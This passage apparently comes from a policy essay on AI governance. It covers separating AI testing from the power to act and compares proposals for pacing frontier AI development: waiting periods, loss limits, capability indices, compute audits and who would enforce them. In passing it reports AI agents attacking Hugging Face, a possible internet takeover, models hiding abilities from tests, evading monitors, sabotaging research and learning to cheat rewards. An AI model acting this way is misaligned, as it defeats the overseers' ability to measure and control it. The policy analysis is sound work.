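American aviation is a closer parallel to separating evaluation from control within a government. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can make rules or ground aircraft. Another 1974 law took the board out of the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, so that the board could criticise the department freely.

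The US National Transportation Safety Board can recommend safety rules, but it depends on the FAA to issue them, which can take years. A fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, killing all 230 people aboard. That December the board publicly urged the FAA to keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks. The FAA issued its rule in 2008, almost 12 years later.

Whether it is worthwhile to separate testing from the power to act depends on how much more honest the testing becomes and how much less often warnings are acted on. Suppose a separate tester, free of pressure, identifies 80% of dangerous models, but the body with the power to stop them acts on only half of the tester's warnings. Together they stop 40%. A single body under political pressure might identify only 60% but act on 80% of its own findings, and so stop 48%, more than the two separate bodies despite its less honest testing.

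The separate tester does better if the other body finds its warnings harder to ignore. If that body acts on 70% of the warnings instead of half, the two together stop 56%. Aviation law already tries to achieve this by requiring the transportation secretary to answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal, though the TWA case shows that a duty to reply doesn't guarantee quick action.

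Britain could require a public reply to its institute's findings without turning the institute into a regulator. The institute would publish its finding, and a minister with the power to delay a release would have to accept it or explain in public why not. For AI, the reply would have to come within days, and the release would have to wait for it. The minister might still want the model released for the sake of the economy, but could no longer ignore the warning.

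## Limits on AI progress tied to capability measurements

Government testers mostly examine models around the time of release. By then the developer may have spent months using the model to build its successor. In 2026 people inside AI companies began asking for limits on the pace of development, which they called "pacing the frontier".

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The request did not specify what should trigger a slowdown or who would order it.

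Supporters also disagree about what pacing is. Lifland and colleagues use it to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level gets built. Amodei uses it to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outside evaluators confirm that they have, without halting training. The think tank IFP supports some preparation but calls the term vague and warns against deciding lightly to slow AI progress.

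### From an open letter to a 14-day wait

Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

His September essay went further and argued for slowing the improvement of the models. He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to "unchecked" progress, and said some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons. These presumably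 include competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed requiring developers that finish training a model that advances the frontier to wait before using it to build better AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

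If each model takes 60 days to help build its successor and all progress stops during the wait, a 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 74 days and slow progress by 19%. A 90-day wait would stretch it to 150 days and slow progress by 60%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff can keep working with the previous model.

The rule is simple because it depends mainly on a date. But someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier and when its training finished, and a developer that updates its models every week could dispute both decisions.

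### Pachocki's limit on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on a measurement instead. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss at that step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Researchers average the loss over text the model has never seen, and a lower average means better prediction.

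Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same result as roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If those figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

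In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures, though he knew they would help competitors judge where the company stood. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

Timing matters because pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's published models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects the next important abilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.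 If companies took a year to negotiate a limit at 0.70, they would probably pass it before they reached an agreement.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of test text is small.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki himself named with his proposal. Loss is hard to compare between companies, because each tests its models on its own text. It is not tied to practical tests of what a model can do, so one cannot tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model could help build a weapon. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. And nobody knows how low it can go, which makes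 it hard to judge how much progress is left.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think the first problem is fairly easy to solve. A third party could create a single test text for all companies. It would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would get an artificially low loss.

### Gains that loss does not show

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's figures and replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. He supports shared measures for pacing but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

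Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. To show this, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that METR used to study Anthropic's acceleration.

The index uses item response theory, a method designed for exams in which people answer different questions. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. In the usual formula, a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 137 should score about 43%, and a model with an ability of 149 about 71%.

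The Epoch Capabilities Index makes it possible to rank models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch publishes.

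Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models show how much the choice of measure matters. The two limits in this table, a minimum loss of 0.88 and a maximum index of 140, are only illustrative.

| Model | Loss | Index | If loss may not go below 0.88 | If the index may not go above 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed | Stopped |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed | Stopped |
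| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped | Allowed |

The two rules give different results for three of the four models. The loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

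The comparison counts strongly against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using loss alongside other measurements. Loss also has an advantage over the index because developers can track it during pretraining, so they could stop a run before it produced a more capable model. They can calculate the index only once a model exists, when staff may already be able to use that model internally.

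### Raising the loss on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, says he thinks changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a developer trains a very capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, and it would comply with any capability limit based on loss.

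A subtler version would change the model's predictions for only one symbol. Suppose one token in 100 in the test text is a symbol that the model would normally predict almost perfectly, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of one in a million. Each appearance then adds about 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.14. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would have a measured loss of 0.90 and pass the table's limit of 0.88. The developer could probably retrain it easily to use the symbol again. JPMorgan similarly got back under its risk limit by changing its risk model while keeping the same trades.

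Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data and briefly retrain the model to recover any ability the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to catch the worst cheating but are less sure about honest changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also alter its loss. An auditor would have to decide whether the developer was gaming the limit or just using a better method.

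A developer can also manipulate the index, lowering its model's score by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities. The index also depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that people choose benchmarks partly in response to the models they have. Two measures might therefore show the same acceleration because they share a flaw, not because models are improving faster.

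### Kaplan's alternative

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Chinese report adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A model that can earn its reward by cheating may learn to cheat, so more of this training could produce less trustworthy models.

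This is a serious objection, but Kaplan has not shown that a limit would make matters worse overall. Companies are already expanding reinforcement learning without one. Larsen and colleagues reply that the omission makes the proposal incomplete, and that companies could add limits on later training once they had a first standard. But they also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through reinforcement learning. If so, a limit on loss would not prevent the outcome that worries them most.

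Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss:

- the overall ability of the finished model, using something like the capability index
- whether it can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

The second is most directly related to the danger, because a model that can't get past its monitors is easier to stop, whatever its score. It is also hard to test, because a model that detects a test may hide the ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reports that Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and acknowledges that there is no firm science of alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend.

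Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the measurements, including those for models that outsiders cannot use. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan also thinks scrutiny from regulators might discourage companies from gaming the measure. But his proposal is mainly about what to measure, and much less about who would stop a company that crossed a limit.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

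In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to slow American AI companies. They had spent less than a week on the proposals and called them tentative, but they described the government's role in more detail than Pachocki or Kaplan later did. They suggested starting with the simplest option and moving to better ones as the government learned how to run them, using only one of the second and third options.

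The first limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for customers.

The second option requires a company to devote minimum shares of its computing power to certain uses. It might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making its models more capable. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. It would then have little reason to pass off capabilities work as safety research, since its rivals could read it.

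The shares would need regular adjustment. Suppose a company now uses half its computing power to improve its models, and the rule cuts that to 5%, a tenfold reduction. If more chips and better methods together tripled what each percentage point could achieve every year, the 5% would achieve as much as the original half in just over two years. The cut should itself slow the search for better methods, so its effect would probably last somewhat longer. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

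The third option would limit which models a company can use to automate AI research. The suggested rule would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, a much longer wait than Amodei's. This would give people at least nine months to discover whether a model would try to sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor before the company could use it for this work.

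Lifland and colleagues prefer the fourth option in principle. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would require that risk to stay below a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that found a safer method could then go faster, instead of facing the same restriction as a careless rival.

The figure of 1% a month is only an example, but it shows how hard such a limit would be to set. A steady risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, or about 45% across five companies at that level if their risks are independent. No assessor can check a 1% figure against experience the way a bank supervisor can check a risk estimate by counting bad trading days. Lifland and colleagues accept that judgements of risk are subjective and that this option is more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious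 government.

### Checking where the computing power goes

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a first step that would not slow anyone down. Companies would regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would verify the reports.

Auditors would check that the computers they know about are doing what the company reports, and they would look for computers they don't know about. The search matters because a small hidden supply can defeat a strict limit. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and may use 10% of them for AI research. If it has another 10,000 chips that the auditors never find, it can double the number it uses for research while every declared chip passes inspection.

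Lifland argues that almost every kind of pacing needs these checks, including rules that don't mention computing power. For example, an auditor enforcing a wait on new models has to know that nobody is running one in an undisclosed data centre, and has to check that the company isn't avoiding the wait by paying to use another company's model for research.

An auditor can compare a company's totals with the records of the chip makers and cloud companies that supplied it, but it is harder to establish what the chips were used for.

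Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that companies can't escape by renaming their work and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. When the purpose of the work is unclear, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. A company might then give up useful safety work because it would use too much of the company's limited allowance.

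Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows that a company can already publish some of these measurements. It gives a snapshot of how Anthropic divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well the company oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these measures.

### Who would do each job

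The proposals assign the four jobs differently.

| Proposal | Who measures | Who sets the limit | Who judges a breach | Who operates the brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | The company, checked by embedded evaluators | Congress | Whoever the law names | The company, under a legal duty |
| Pachocki's common limits | Each company, on its own code | The companies | Nobody named | Each company |
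| Kaplan's set of measures | Each company, checked by embedded evaluators | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| AI Futures: pause | No capability measurement needed | Government | Government | The company, on government orders |
| AI Futures: minimum shares | Auditors for computing power, government for capability | Government | Auditors | The company, on government orders |
| AI Futures: nine-month wait | Auditors | Government | Auditors | The company, on government orders |
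| AI Futures: risk ceiling | Outside assessors | Government | Government, relying on the assessors | The company, on government orders |
| Verified compute disclosures | The company, checked by auditors | No limit | Auditors, for false reports | No brake |

Pachocki's proposal has the largest gap, because nobody is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken its promise. Larsen and colleagues would support even a simple limit on loss if a reasonable third party judged whether companies had breached it.

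His proposal also needs someone to judge when the limit can be lifted. The companies would stop at a certain loss until their monitoring reached a milestone. If each company could decide for itself that it had reached the milestone, it could obey the limit on loss and still go ahead whenever it liked.

### Automatic triggers and discretion

An automatic trigger takes effect without anyone having to decide that a slowdown is justified. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because a number leaves less room for argument. Such a limit can also take effect quickly, which matters when the loss may fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

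An automatic trigger can stop the wrong model. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so anyone who sets a limit now is partly guessing. If the limit is too strict, companies lose months on harmless models, and if it is too lenient, a dangerous ability may appear before the limit applies.

People with discretion can consider evidence the rule leaves out, but they can also be persuaded to make unwarranted exceptions. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model will find experts to argue that its case is special.

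A rule could pause training automatically when a company crossed the limit, and let people outside the company decide whether and when it could restart. A false alarm would stop training only for as long as it took to examine the alarm. The company would have a strong reason to supply evidence quickly, because any delay would prolong the pause. Most company frameworks instead leave the decision to stop to discretion, so delay works in the company's favour.

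A limit on AI progress can apply regardless of what evaluations find. Lifland gives the example of allowing companies to use only 10% of their computing power for AI research for as long as AI is rapidly improving itself. He calls this unconditional pacing. It avoids disputes over capability scores, and companies gain nothing from a low score. But it also slows companies when their models are safe, and someone still has to verify that they stay within the 10% limit.

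Several of these limits share another problem, which the AI Futures Project calls overhang. If a rule stops large training runs but not research, companies will keep finding better training methods that they can't yet use. When the limit ends, or when one company breaks it, progress could jump. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raised the same concern about a limit on pretraining. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on pretraining methods. They still think a slowdown with an overhang is worthwhile if the extra time does more good than the later jump does harm, and some limits may never end or may end only gradually.

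### Who should hold the brake

A company can stop its own work faster than anyone else can, and its executives know best what they would be stopping. OpenAI has built a system that stops its work within seconds of an order. But a company that stops alone loses customers and money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the public should let the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares.

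The form of a limit affects who gains from it. A fixed ceiling like Pachocki's stops the leading company first and lets the others catch up, while a waiting period like Amodei's slows every company and keeps the leader ahead. This somewhat supports the charge that Anthropic's proposals would protect its position, although Anthropic adopted a waiting period before any law required one. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect the 14-day wait to hurt the company much, though other news may also have moved the price.

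A government can slow all its AI companies at once, so none has to slow down first. It can also permit coordination that competition law might otherwise forbid. The Federal Aviation Administration's limit on 737 production shows that a government can restrain a powerful manufacturer when it can count the product and block its sale. AI capability is harder to count than aircraft, but the number of chips used for research and the number of days since a model finished training are closer to what the FAA could check.

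The main worry about government control is misuse. Officials could set a limit just above a preferred company's model and just below a rival's, or trade an exemption for political favours. They might also never slow development if they thought their country's success depended on speed. IFP also raises the possibility that public anger about AI could lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Lifland and colleagues respond by starting with limits on computing power, which outsiders can check more easily than an official's opinion about risk.

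So far American officials have had more success with investigations and lawsuits. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. A court can order a company to stop, but it usually acts after the harm is done and can take years.

A separate body could have the power to pause a company's AI development, with that power and the body's funding set in law. The government would write the limit in advance, evaluators would supply the measurements, and the body would decide only whether a company had exceeded the limit and when it could resume. It would have to publish its reasons, so favouritism would be easier to see. A government could still influence the body by replacing its leaders or changing the law, but people could notice that step and challenge it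 in court. The body would also need its own technical staff, or it would depend on the company's explanation of every disputed measurement.

### If China does not slow down

The most common objection to any American limit is that Chinese developers would overtake American ones. Amodei shares part of this concern. He thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither possible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

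Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and could steal American models or methods. If American models were less advanced, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

The strength of this reply depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying American models. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and American progress runs at half speed for a year. If the Chinese developers copy nothing, they make twelve months' progress while the Americans make six, and the gap shrinks to two months. If half of their progress depends on American models and that half also slows to half speed, they make nine months' progress and the gap shrinks only to five months.

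On those assumptions, the United States could slow down for about a year but perhaps not two. If American companies kept discovering training methods they were not allowed to use, however, they would create an overhang, and someone could steal the methods and use them at once in a country without the limit. Lifland therefore wants to slow research as well as training runs.

An agreement with China would remove much of the problem, and both Amodei and the AI Futures Project want to move towards one. It would need even better verification than a domestic limit, because each country's auditors would have to trust reports from the other's data centres. A loss that each company measures on its own private code would be of little use to either side.
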